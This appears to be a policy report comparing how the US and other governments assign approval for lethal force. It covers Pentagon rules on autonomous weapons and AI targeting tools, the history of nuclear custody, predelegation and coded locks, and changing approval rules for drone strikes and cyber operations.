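The most important and least precise requirement on the checklist is that a weapon's commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

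Horowitz says his office deliberately left the words "in the loop" out when it wrote the current text, although many people take the standard to mean that a human must approve each attack. He gives the example of a future missile with AI targeting that a pilot launches where enemy jamming has cut communications. A commander has authorised the use of force, and the pilot has decided to fire. The missile then searches for a target by itself, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks this meets the standard because identifiable people made informed decisions and remain responsible for the result.

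In June 2026 a Pentagon official told reporters that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such statement. Voters and members of Congress who rely on the official's account would think the rules are stricter than they are.

Horowitz's argument is strongest when little time passes between the human decision and the strike. A pilot who fires a missile at bombers over open sea knows roughly what the missile will encounter, but a commander who sends a drone to patrol a town for six hours doesn't, because a family may arrive after the launch. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to stay within the time and area that the commander intends. It sets no maximum for either, so the three officials have to decide how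 long a single human decision can remain valid. Horowitz expects autonomy to be easier to justify against ships and planes than against individual people, and thinks an autonomous tank would need much closer oversight.

### Tools that only recommend targets

A language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve falls outside senior review for two separate reasons.

First, the tool is not a weapon, so the directive excludes it. Even the directive's ordinary testing requirements do not cover it, although other Pentagon rules may. The exclusion is fairly new, and the directive's 2012 version did not list it.

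Second, the tool would probably be exempt from senior review even if the Pentagon treated it as part of a weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank selected targets, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. A model can therefore find a vehicle, an officer can select it and a guided missile can destroy it without any part of the process counting as autonomous.

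Whether a weapon needs joint approval can depend on what it means for an operator to select a target. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". If a model searches sixty vehicles and lists the ten most worth striking, it has arguably identified the targets. The directive has no test to distinguish an officer who studies the evidence for each vehicle, and is therefore still selecting targets, from one who approves all ten in a few seconds and is mostly confirming the software's choice.

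In April 2026, officials approved a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the report, the doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current systems a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official responded that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's passage is about future systems.

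Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should count software as a weapon if it assigns targets to drones and orders them to strike. They point out that the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they do rather than what they are made of. Such software would fit that definition, but people still read it as covering only the drones. Bondar and Mande would rewrite the definition to include any agent, whether inside a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They also want the military to build this software quickly and begin experimenting with autonomy now.

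Bondar and Mande's definition would still exclude tools like the one that ranks vehicles, because such a tool cannot strike anything until an officer approves. They also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That test is much broader than their definition. It would cover the tool, but it could also cover mapping and logistics software. Senior officials would struggle to review all of it, especially as the Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days of release and each one could count as a substantial change.

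Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to make the existing definitions more precise. He asks how broadly the phrase "specific target group" can be read. The directive already rules out general classes, such as every tank of a certain model. He considers a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if they struck unlawfully. Tan also finds it unclear how AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders fit into the Pentagon's categories.

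Tan's changes would be easier to adopt and would help the three officials and the services apply the current rules consistently. But labeling a recommendation tool more clearly would not by itself require anyone to review it. To require a review, the Pentagon would have to remove the exclusion for systems that are not weapons or write a separate approval rule for software that influences targeting. A separate rule seems more workable because it could cover the tool's function and testing without sending every update to the Vice Chairman.

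### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary until about 3 September 2026 to update the directive. No revised text appears to have been made public by 6 December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. The law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so the committees may learn of a new version before the public does. Until a new version is published, the 2023 text is the latest public statement of who has to approve what.

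The White House wants the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", but the order does not specify whether the Secretary should keep the three approvals. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS that he feared a rush to remove people from decisions to kill. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he expects the military to want weapons that work reliably.

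On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new Pentagon organisation that may want many of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the planners intend to nominate its commander by 7 January and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. They want it to have some of the powers of a military service. The planners wrote that if Congress does not provide these, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

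The 2023 directive would apply to the new command, because it covers every part of the Department. But it requires only the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command, and defence agencies and field activities to submit weapons for review. If the new command starts developing its own weapons, the revision will need to add its commander to that list. Otherwise, the command could need approval for a weapon that no one has a clear duty to submit.

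### Escalation in Britain, named officers in Australia and waivers at Homeland Security

The United Kingdom decides who must approve an AI system mainly by its level of risk. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, covers AI throughout British defence, not only in weapons. Defence organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and the cases with the greatest risk go to ministers. A tool that only recommends targets could therefore go to a minister, while in the United States it would not go even to an Under Secretary under Directive 3000.09. However, the British approach depends on honest risk ratings, and a project team that wants to move quickly has a reason to rate its own system as low-risk.

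Escalating a decision to ministers also changes who must answer for it. Ministers sit in Parliament, where other members can question them directly. The American Under Secretaries need Senate confirmation but do not sit in Congress, and the public may never learn that they approved a weapon.

Australia's Department of Defence gives responsibility to Accountable Officers. Naming one person makes it easier to identify who was responsible. When three officials must approve a weapon, each may assume that the others have looked more closely, especially if all three have the same checklist. But naming an Accountable Officer does not by itself require a second person to agree, so a mistake by that officer may go unnoticed.

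The US Department of Homeland Security gives one official even more discretion. Under its revised AI directive, Directive 139-08, the chief AI officer alone can waive even the department's bans on particular uses of AI. A waiver under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a request from a senior official, approval from the Deputy Secretary and an urgent military need, and the Secretary has to notify Congress. That waiver can exempt a weapon from senior review but not from a ban, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of weapon.

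## Nuclear weapons: civilian custody, technical locks and advance authority

After 1945, American weapon designers, civilian officials and the military disagreed about who should hold atomic bombs, whether commanders could use them without asking the President, and whether the bombs should have coded locks to prevent unauthorized use. These disputes began long before the United States wrote rules for autonomous weapons. The government has since released many of the records, often after long resistance, so historians can compare the official rules with what people did.

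### Why civilians held the first bombs

According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), Congress considered and rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help govern and run a new atomic agency. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five full-time civilians. The President could order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which members of both houses of Congress oversaw the programme.

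Custody meant accounting for, guarding, inspecting and repairing the bombs, and making them available for training and research. It limited the military even though it did not include the power to order the bombs' use, because bomber crews could not drop bombs that the custodian kept locked in storage.

Norris Bradbury directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists had designed the bombs. He thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain, and that inspections by skilled civilians would lead to better designs. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organisation, replied that people who might use a bomb in battle needed experience of handling, assembling and repairing it. He also wanted a single line of authority from the President to the fighting units. He wrote that if "two masters" controlled one function, people might fail to act because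 they were confused about whose job it was.

In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union began to blockade Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the military custody of the atomic bombs. The United States had sent bombers to Europe but had kept the atomic bombs at home. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement and the world situation. An extract from a historian's account on CrimeReads describes an earlier conversation between Truman and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman said he did not want to use the bomb again. When Lilienthal said the Commission felt the same, Truman answered, "That's why I believe in a civilian Commission."

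### NSC-30 and the decision to use the bomb

When Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked in May 1948 who could order an atomic attack, nobody had yet put the answer in writing. He listed several possibilities, including that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might act on their own initiative. A State Department official thought the power had to rest with the President, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, an entry that the historian Alex Wellerstein began for The President and the Bomb, treats these exchanges as evidence that sole presidential authority was not obvious at the time.

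The National Security Council answered in September with NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the President. Wellerstein's entry suggests that it may have been the first report to do so formally. NSC-30 also advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use the weapons, arguing that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war and that any sign of hesitation might encourage a Soviet attack. It still called for the military to plan for their use.

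State Department officials saw problems with this. One warned that poor preparation could force a President to decide within a few hours and under great pressure. Another, Butterworth, complained in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs* that the paper had reached his office only a few hours before comments were due, so he could examine it only briefly.

### How the military gained custody

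By 1950 the Commission depended on the military to look after the weapons. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the Commission had 11 staff, and about 500 military personnel guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs under its supervision. According to the Department of Defense history, the Commission did not have enough people to do this work itself. The military had most of the physical control of the weapons, although civilians still had legal custody.

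The formal transfer happened in steps. Early bombs had a nuclear core that crews could store separately from the rest of the weapon. In June 1950 Truman let the military keep the non-nuclear parts in Britain, while the Commission kept the cores in the United States. Bombers could then get ready sooner, but they couldn't carry out an atomic attack until the cores arrived.

In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman agreed to give the Air Force a small number of nuclear cores. Gordon Dean, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had expected to advise him on any such request. By the time Dean learned of the request and called the White House, Truman had already decided. The weapons went to Guam in June.

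In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that the Pentagon should have custody of weapons overseas, and of as many at home as it needed to be ready for war. President Eisenhower allowed more nuclear cores to go to Guam and aircraft carriers in 1953, and by 1959 the Pentagon had full custody of all weapons at the services' storage sites. The early transfers did not need a new law, because the 1946 Act already let the President order them. The military had strong arguments by then, because its technicians had proved competent and the number of weapons was growing quickly. But the transfers removed a physical check, since commanders no longer needed a civilian agency to hand over a weapon, although they still needed the President's permission to use it.

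### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

In 1956 the government abandoned NSC-30's advice against deciding in advance on nuclear use. *The President and the Bomb* quotes a new sentence in NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”, that allowed the President to authorise nuclear use ahead of time. Officials feared that a surprise attack on Washington could kill the President or cut his communications before he could order a response. The resulting arrangement, which historians call predelegation, gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies.

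The drafting took more than three years. In March 1956 Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy statement, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Later that year he approved separate instructions that let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. The State Department's policy planners drafted the wider authorisation in January 1957, and Eisenhower approved guidelines in May. State and Defense officials then drafted detailed instructions, which National Security Council staff analysed for the President. The Joint Chiefs wrote the versions for individual commanders, and Eisenhower approved them in late 1959.

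*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions so that no commander could assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating to a local commander would go too far, and did not want senior commanders to pass this authority down without his approval. He expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and they had to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the President or a successor.

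The rules were still much the same in 1964, when McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised them in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. The table follows his summary.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the President? | Permitted nuclear response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Against military targets in the air or at sea |
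| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that calls for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger the command | Against the attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

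The assault in the last row could be nuclear or conventional. Burr points out that if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower's edits limited who could act and for how long, but they still allowed a general who could not reach the President to turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

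### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they were in force during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. By January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that predelegation was not in the national interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended an updated version of the instructions, which Johnson approved.

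That autumn Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the presidential election, argued for giving NATO's supreme commander some authority to use nuclear weapons. Johnson said in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled their use. Bundy told him that this was inaccurate and left him open to a charge of deception. Bundy preferred to say that presidential instructions existed for a few very specific emergencies, which would have revealed the delegation but not its details. Johnson never corrected the record, according to the National Security Archive.

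Time's *The Fear & the Facts* reported during the campaign that Johnson and both his predecessors had delegated this authority. It also reported that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had received written notice in 1957 of plans to give NATO's commander such powers. But voters could not see the instructions, so they had to choose between a magazine report and the President's word.

The orders also contained a serious flaw. At a meeting on 14 October 1968, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson that they required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack and the President was dead or missing, according to the meeting notes (White House, 1968). Burr (2012) explains in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that commanders had to respond this way even if only one country had attacked,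 or if the attack was accidental or non-nuclear. Bundy's summary four years earlier had mentioned retaliation only against the Soviet Union. If Johnson relied on it, he would not have known that he had also approved an attack on China.

Johnson's advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs, recommended letting commanders make a limited response against the country responsible and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day. The surviving records do not show why nobody had corrected the orders sooner.

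Historians had to wait decades to study any of this in detail. The existence of the instructions became more widely known in the early 1980s, but the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, obtained the first substantial documents only in 1998. It received Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, eight years after asking for them, with some passages still secret. The record of the 1968 meeting took nine years to obtain. An appeals panel reviewed one set of 96 documents, including three on predelegation, and in 81 cases overruled the agencies that wanted to keep information secret.

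There were some good reasons for secrecy. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. But those allies had an interest in knowing whether a general could start a nuclear war from their territory. The government was still cautious in 1998, long after circumstances had changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that year that a White House official would not comment on predelegation, although other sources said parts of it still existed.

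### Dual-key control and the first coded locks

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe under an arrangement often called dual-key control, in which two parties each control something essential, so neither can fire the weapon alone. The ally typically owned the aircraft or missile, while American custodians controlled the warhead. Control was similarly divided inside the United States. As late as 1969, National Guard crews ran more than half of the country's active air defence units, but separate federal detachments controlled access to the plugs that armed their Nike Hercules warheads.

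Members of the Joint Committee toured NATO bases in late 1960 and disapproved of what they saw. In a closed session recorded by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said American custody was often only a "token". Some allied aircraft stood on runways with American nuclear weapons on board. Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that most members of Congress wrongly believed the military was following the custody law. He wanted the law changed if it no longer suited the way NATO operated.

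Two weapons scientists advising the committee, Harold Agnew and John Foster, had studied an electronic lock that could stop rebelling allied officers, or anyone who seized a weapon, from using it without a code that Americans controlled. The Commission's laboratories quickly began to develop the device, now called a permissive action link.

Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American forces, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160) on 6 June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on four possible aims for the locks:

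- stopping a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon;
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner expected the available equipment to deter unauthorised use by military units and to give probably decisive protection against a disturbed individual. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because thieves might bypass the lock unless the weapon destroyed itself when they tried. He left the legal question to others. He also noted that officials could keep the code at any level of command, or even give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the level of control that existed before the locks. The lock could therefore enforce a decision about whose consent was needed only if that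 person kept the code from everyone else.

The Joint Chiefs accepted locks for weapons in allied hands but worried about extending them to weapons held only by Americans. Lemnitzer argued that an enemy strike on a headquarters or a communications failure could leave American forces "disarmed in effect", with weapons they could not use. The committee shared some of his concern. Holifield complained that the administration had gone further than members intended, and recalled a NATO base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach headquarters in Paris.

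The locks also conflicted with predelegation. If a commander had authority to act after losing contact with Washington, someone at his end needed the code. Keeping the code in Washington would protect against a reckless commander but could also stop a responsible one from carrying out instructions the President had approved.

Wiesner had estimated that crews could finish installing the locks by August 1964, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million. In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority. But a July 1964 schedule (Department of Defense, 1964) still listed requirements for 1965 and 1966.

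### The Minuteman code dispute

NSAM-160 did not cover the Minuteman, a long-range nuclear missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. According to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman*, in August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for the missile to wait for a feasibility study.

McNamara later remembered making sure that the Minuteman had locks. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and became a prominent critic of nuclear policy. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed the locks but set the code to eight zeros. He wrote that every crew knew the code, and that his launch checklist required him to confirm that every digit was still zero. Blair thought the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about locks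 interfering with a wartime order. When he told McNamara about the code in January 2004, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denied the story and told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. In its reply, as quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020), it added that a launch requires commands from two separate control centres and codes that neither centre stores.

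Blair (2015) responded with extracts from Air Force documents. A 1973 technical manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a programme to prevent an unauthorised launch while one crew member slept. To do this, the command had to remove the enabling code from the control centre, which also removed the centre's "independent launch capability". New panels then required a code that arrived with the launch order.

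The official history is the best evidence here, because the command wrote it for its own use decades before the dispute began. It confirms Blair's main point, that crews had the enabling code in their bunkers before 1977. The exact digits of the code are less certain. The manual supports Blair, but it describes normal conditions, so his account of an actual launch also depends on the checklist and his own memory. Blair used the system in place before 1977, while the Air Force's statement that control centres do not store the codes describes the later one.

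Blair had publicly urged the Air Force to activate the locks as a defence against terrorists, but the command's history connects the change to a plan to cut staff, which had little to do with McNamara's policy. With fewer crews working more frequent shifts, the Air Force wanted to let one crew member sleep and needed a technical safeguard to replace that person's oversight. The National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command now provide the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

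Secrecy also affected people inside the government. In a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that even presidents and defence secretaries were often unaware of the dangers. McNamara did not know how his own safeguard worked, even after seven years running the Pentagon.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Custody could restrain the military in the 1940s partly because bombs were scarce and each was in only one place. In April 1947, the United States had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. By contrast, a developer can give the Pentagon a copy of an AI model and still keep the original, and the Pentagon can run that copy on many computers. The developer would struggle to confirm that a customer had deleted every copy. It has more control if the model stays on its own servers, where it can cut off access. But NSPM-11 now directs agencies to make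 sure that no company can do this.

The Atomic Energy Commission is also a poor precedent for a company that wants to veto military uses. Commissioners were public officials, and the President could overrule them, as Truman did in 1951. A closer equivalent to the commission would be a civilian agency that held AI models and released them to the military on the President's orders.

Locks work best on a device with one dangerous use. A language model might summarise fuel reports as well as rank targets, and a lock on the whole model would stop both. Engineers could instead lock only the function that sends a strike order to a weapon, but the model could still influence an officer's choice of target before then. Because updates can change a model's behaviour, permission to use one version should not automatically cover the next.

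Wiesner's point about codes also applies to software. If a system requires two people to approve a strike but an administrator holds both passwords, the administrator can approve it alone. Inspectors would need to check who has the passwords and how people use them, because they could not find this problem by reading the written rule.

Predelegation offers a closer comparison, since officials also have to write rules for AI systems before they know the circumstances. Eisenhower named the commanders who could act, defined the emergencies and ended their authority once they could reach the President. Those limits would suit an AI system that may lose contact with its operators. But the orders that Johnson's advisers corrected in 1968 show how a bad rule can survive several reviews. A human commander might have held back after noticing that China had not attacked anyone, but an automated system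 following the same rule would have attacked China too, unless its designers had made it check who was responsible.

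## Drone strikes and cyber operations: moving approval between the White House and commanders

Drone strikes and cyber operations are routine, unlike the emergencies covered by nuclear predelegation, which never happened. Since 2012, three presidents have changed who may approve these strikes and operations, mostly by replacing one classified document with another, which requires no vote in Congress.

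### Drone strikes under Obama

In May 2013 President Obama issued *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, usually known as the Presidential Policy Guidance. It covered strikes on terrorists and operations to capture them outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities", which roughly means war zones.

Obama approved operational plans and did not have to approve every strike. Each plan set out the goals, the legal basis, how long the authority lasted and which weapons and surveillance aircraft an agency could use. An agency that carried out strikes, such as the Pentagon, could then nominate individuals as targets. Its chief lawyer had to confirm that each person was a lawful target, and its staff had to write a profile that noted gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center, a separate intelligence body, wrote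 its own assessment. The file then went to the Deputies Committee, made up of second-ranking officials from State, Defense, Justice, the CIA and other agencies.

The heads of those agencies, known as Principals, reviewed the proposed target next. If they all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the target after notifying the President, but could not delegate that decision. The President decided if the target was an American, or if the Principals disagreed and the nominating agency still wanted to go ahead.

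An objection therefore sent the decision to the President but did not itself stop the operation. An earlier process seems to have been stricter. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* cites a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Those strikes needed approval from seven decision makers, including the President, and a single dissent stopped the operation.

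Even after a target was approved, the agency could strike only with near certainty that the right person was there and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible. If a brief opportunity arose to strike in a way the plan did not allow, the agency could ask for an exception, but only the President could grant it.

### Trump's 2017 rules and Biden's reversal

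Trump replaced Obama's guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). An agency could now propose "operating principles" for a whole campaign, without distinguishing named leaders from other targets. Each proposal had to state how often the agency expected to strike and how far down the ranks it wanted to delegate approval.

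The President still had to approve action against any new terrorist group, and in two other situations that the government redacted from the public text. In all other cases, the Deputies could give final approval if no agency objected. Obama's guidance had required an individual target to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, but Trump's rules required only that the target's group pose such a threat or already be fighting the United States.

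President Trump's rules let commanders in the field decide on attacks within broad principles, according to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*. President Biden suspended these rules after taking office. In October 2022 he issued the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, under which the President approved each country's plan and each named target. According to Kokotakis (2023), the memorandum applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria.

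Under Obama, an agency head could approve a named target if the Principals were unanimous. Biden removed that option, so his policies were not quite the "carbon copies" of Obama's second-term policies that a senior defence official described to CBS.

| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | An agency that carries out strikes | The head of such an agency, for a campaign or a single operation | The head of such an agency |
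| Who reviews | Lawyers, the National Counterterrorism Center, a White House counterterrorism group and the Deputies | The same bodies, though the Center's assessment is required only "where feasible" | The same bodies as in 2013; review by the Principals is optional for named targets |
| Who approves | The President approves plans; an agency head approves names if the Principals agree | The President for new groups and some other cases; otherwise the Deputies. Each proposal sets who approves individual operations | The President approves country plans and names |
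| Harm to civilians | Near certainty of none; only the President can allow exceptions | Near certainty of none; proposals can include exceptions | Near certainty of none; only the President can allow exceptions |
| Disagreements | Go to the Principals, then the President | Go up through the National Security Council's committees | Go to more senior officials; the President decides on names |

All three presidents kept "near certainty" as the standard for protecting civilians. They differed mainly in who could set it aside. Under Trump's rules, an agency could write an exception into its proposal, and the Deputies may have been able to approve it without the president's approval, depending on what the blacked-out passages require.

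Under both Trump and Biden, American forces could carry out some strikes to defend themselves and their foreign partners without White House approval. Africa Command, which runs American operations in most of Africa, says its headquarters typically authorises defensive strikes. How commanders define self-defence can therefore matter as much as the approval rules, especially where American troops accompany local forces that are often under attack.

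### The 2025 changes

Trump revoked Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his own 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The following month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Africa Command's leaders in Germany and signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and reduced White House oversight of strikes and raids. CBS News could not establish whether other commands had received the same directive, or whether it kept earlier requirements such as having two independent sources of intelligence.

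The directive may simply have applied the 2017 rules, which allow different levels of delegation for different campaigns. If so, agencies still propose operations and the National Security Council reviews them, but commanders decide on more of the individual strikes.

An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said military leaders thought the Biden White House had been too involved in approving strikes and had slowed attacks on targets that could soon disappear. A National Security Council spokesman blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). The official who spoke to CBS expected the new process to damage terrorist groups faster but also to raise the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

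### Strike counts and civilian harm

Drone strikes averaged about one a day in Trump's first three months in office, up from one every 5.4 days under Obama, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures cited in the Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy*.

But this roughly fivefold increase came before Trump issued his 2017 rules, so they cannot have caused it. Stimson noted at the time that Trump had issued no new orders or regulations on drones. He had, however, restored the CIA's role in lethal strikes, and he may have been more willing to approve what the military proposed. The increase was also calculated by comparing three busy months with an average for Obama's presidency. A president can avoid the rules by declaring a country an area of active hostilities, as Biden's memorandum expressly allowed.

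The effect on civilians is harder to measure. More strikes will usually kill more civilians even if commanders take just as much care over each one, so a fair comparison would use civilian deaths per strike in the same country before and after a change in who approves strikes. The type of target and the quality of intelligence would also have to stay similar. Armed forces and outside monitors often disagree about who was a civilian. The anonymous official's warning to CBS is plausible, but the official gave it before the new process had produced results.

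The White House report lists eight countries and regions where the American military used force in 2025, including Somalia, Yemen, Nigeria and the Caribbean, but does not give the number of strikes or civilian deaths. According to the report, Trump ordered the strikes on alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, and directed those on the Houthis in Yemen and on Iran's nuclear sites. He was starting new campaigns himself in the same year that he gave commanders more freedom.

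### Cyber operations under PPD-20

The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* of October 2012, better known as PPD-20, was Obama's main directive on cyber operations. It required the President's specific approval for any operation "reasonably likely" to result in loss of life, serious retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. Operations likely to have effects inside the United States generally needed his approval too.

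The head of the department that wanted to run an operation decided whether it was likely to cross this threshold. This left a lot to the judgment of someone who had an interest in the outcome. Planners had to coordinate with departments such as State and Justice, which gave other agencies some protection. A White House working group discussed policy questions and could send disputes to the Deputies and then the Principals. Officials also had to give reasons for policy decisions so that later proposals with similar risks could follow them.

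PPD-20 generally required the United States to get consent from any country where it expected an operation to have effects, and from any country that hosted American computers used in the operation. Military actions that the President had approved and operations in self-defence were exempt, and he could grant other exceptions.

PPD-20 predelegated limited authority to the Secretary of Defense, who could act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to reach the President. The action had to be nonlethal, no larger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the Secretary had to report it to the President as soon as possible.

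### NSPM-13 and delegation to the Pentagon

John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote in his memoir that cyber operations were "frozen solid" when he arrived. That August Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13).

The memorandum is classified, so outsiders have had to infer its contents from officials' remarks. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that it allows the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations. Chesney (2020), in *The Pentagon’s General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, notes that earlier official statements also limited the delegation to actions that fall short of a use of force and would not cause death,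 destruction or significant economic impact. Chesney adds that outsiders don't know how strictly the Pentagon interprets "time-sensitive".

NSPM-13 also changed how agencies settled disagreements. Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, cites a Joint Staff officer's account that whoever held the delegated power could make coordination decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise have made. He also cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon could overrule a State Department objection without giving a reason or telling the White House. Under PPD-20, such an objection could have gone to the Deputies.

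In 2018 the military used its new powers to cut off internet access at a Russian "troll farm" known for spreading disinformation. The following year, a White House cybersecurity official said that the new process was much quicker and had produced "operational success" (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*). In 2023 General Paul Nakasone, who led U.S. Cyber Command, said that the pace of operations in 2020 was "nothing like the pace of 2023", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

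Approvals probably became faster, since officials who disagreed about the policy agreed that they had. It is less certain that the operations achieved more. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have increased the pace of operations under any rules, and most of the people who reported successes wanted to keep the delegation. Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked for measures of success that went beyond counting operations.

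### The 2022 dispute between State and Defense

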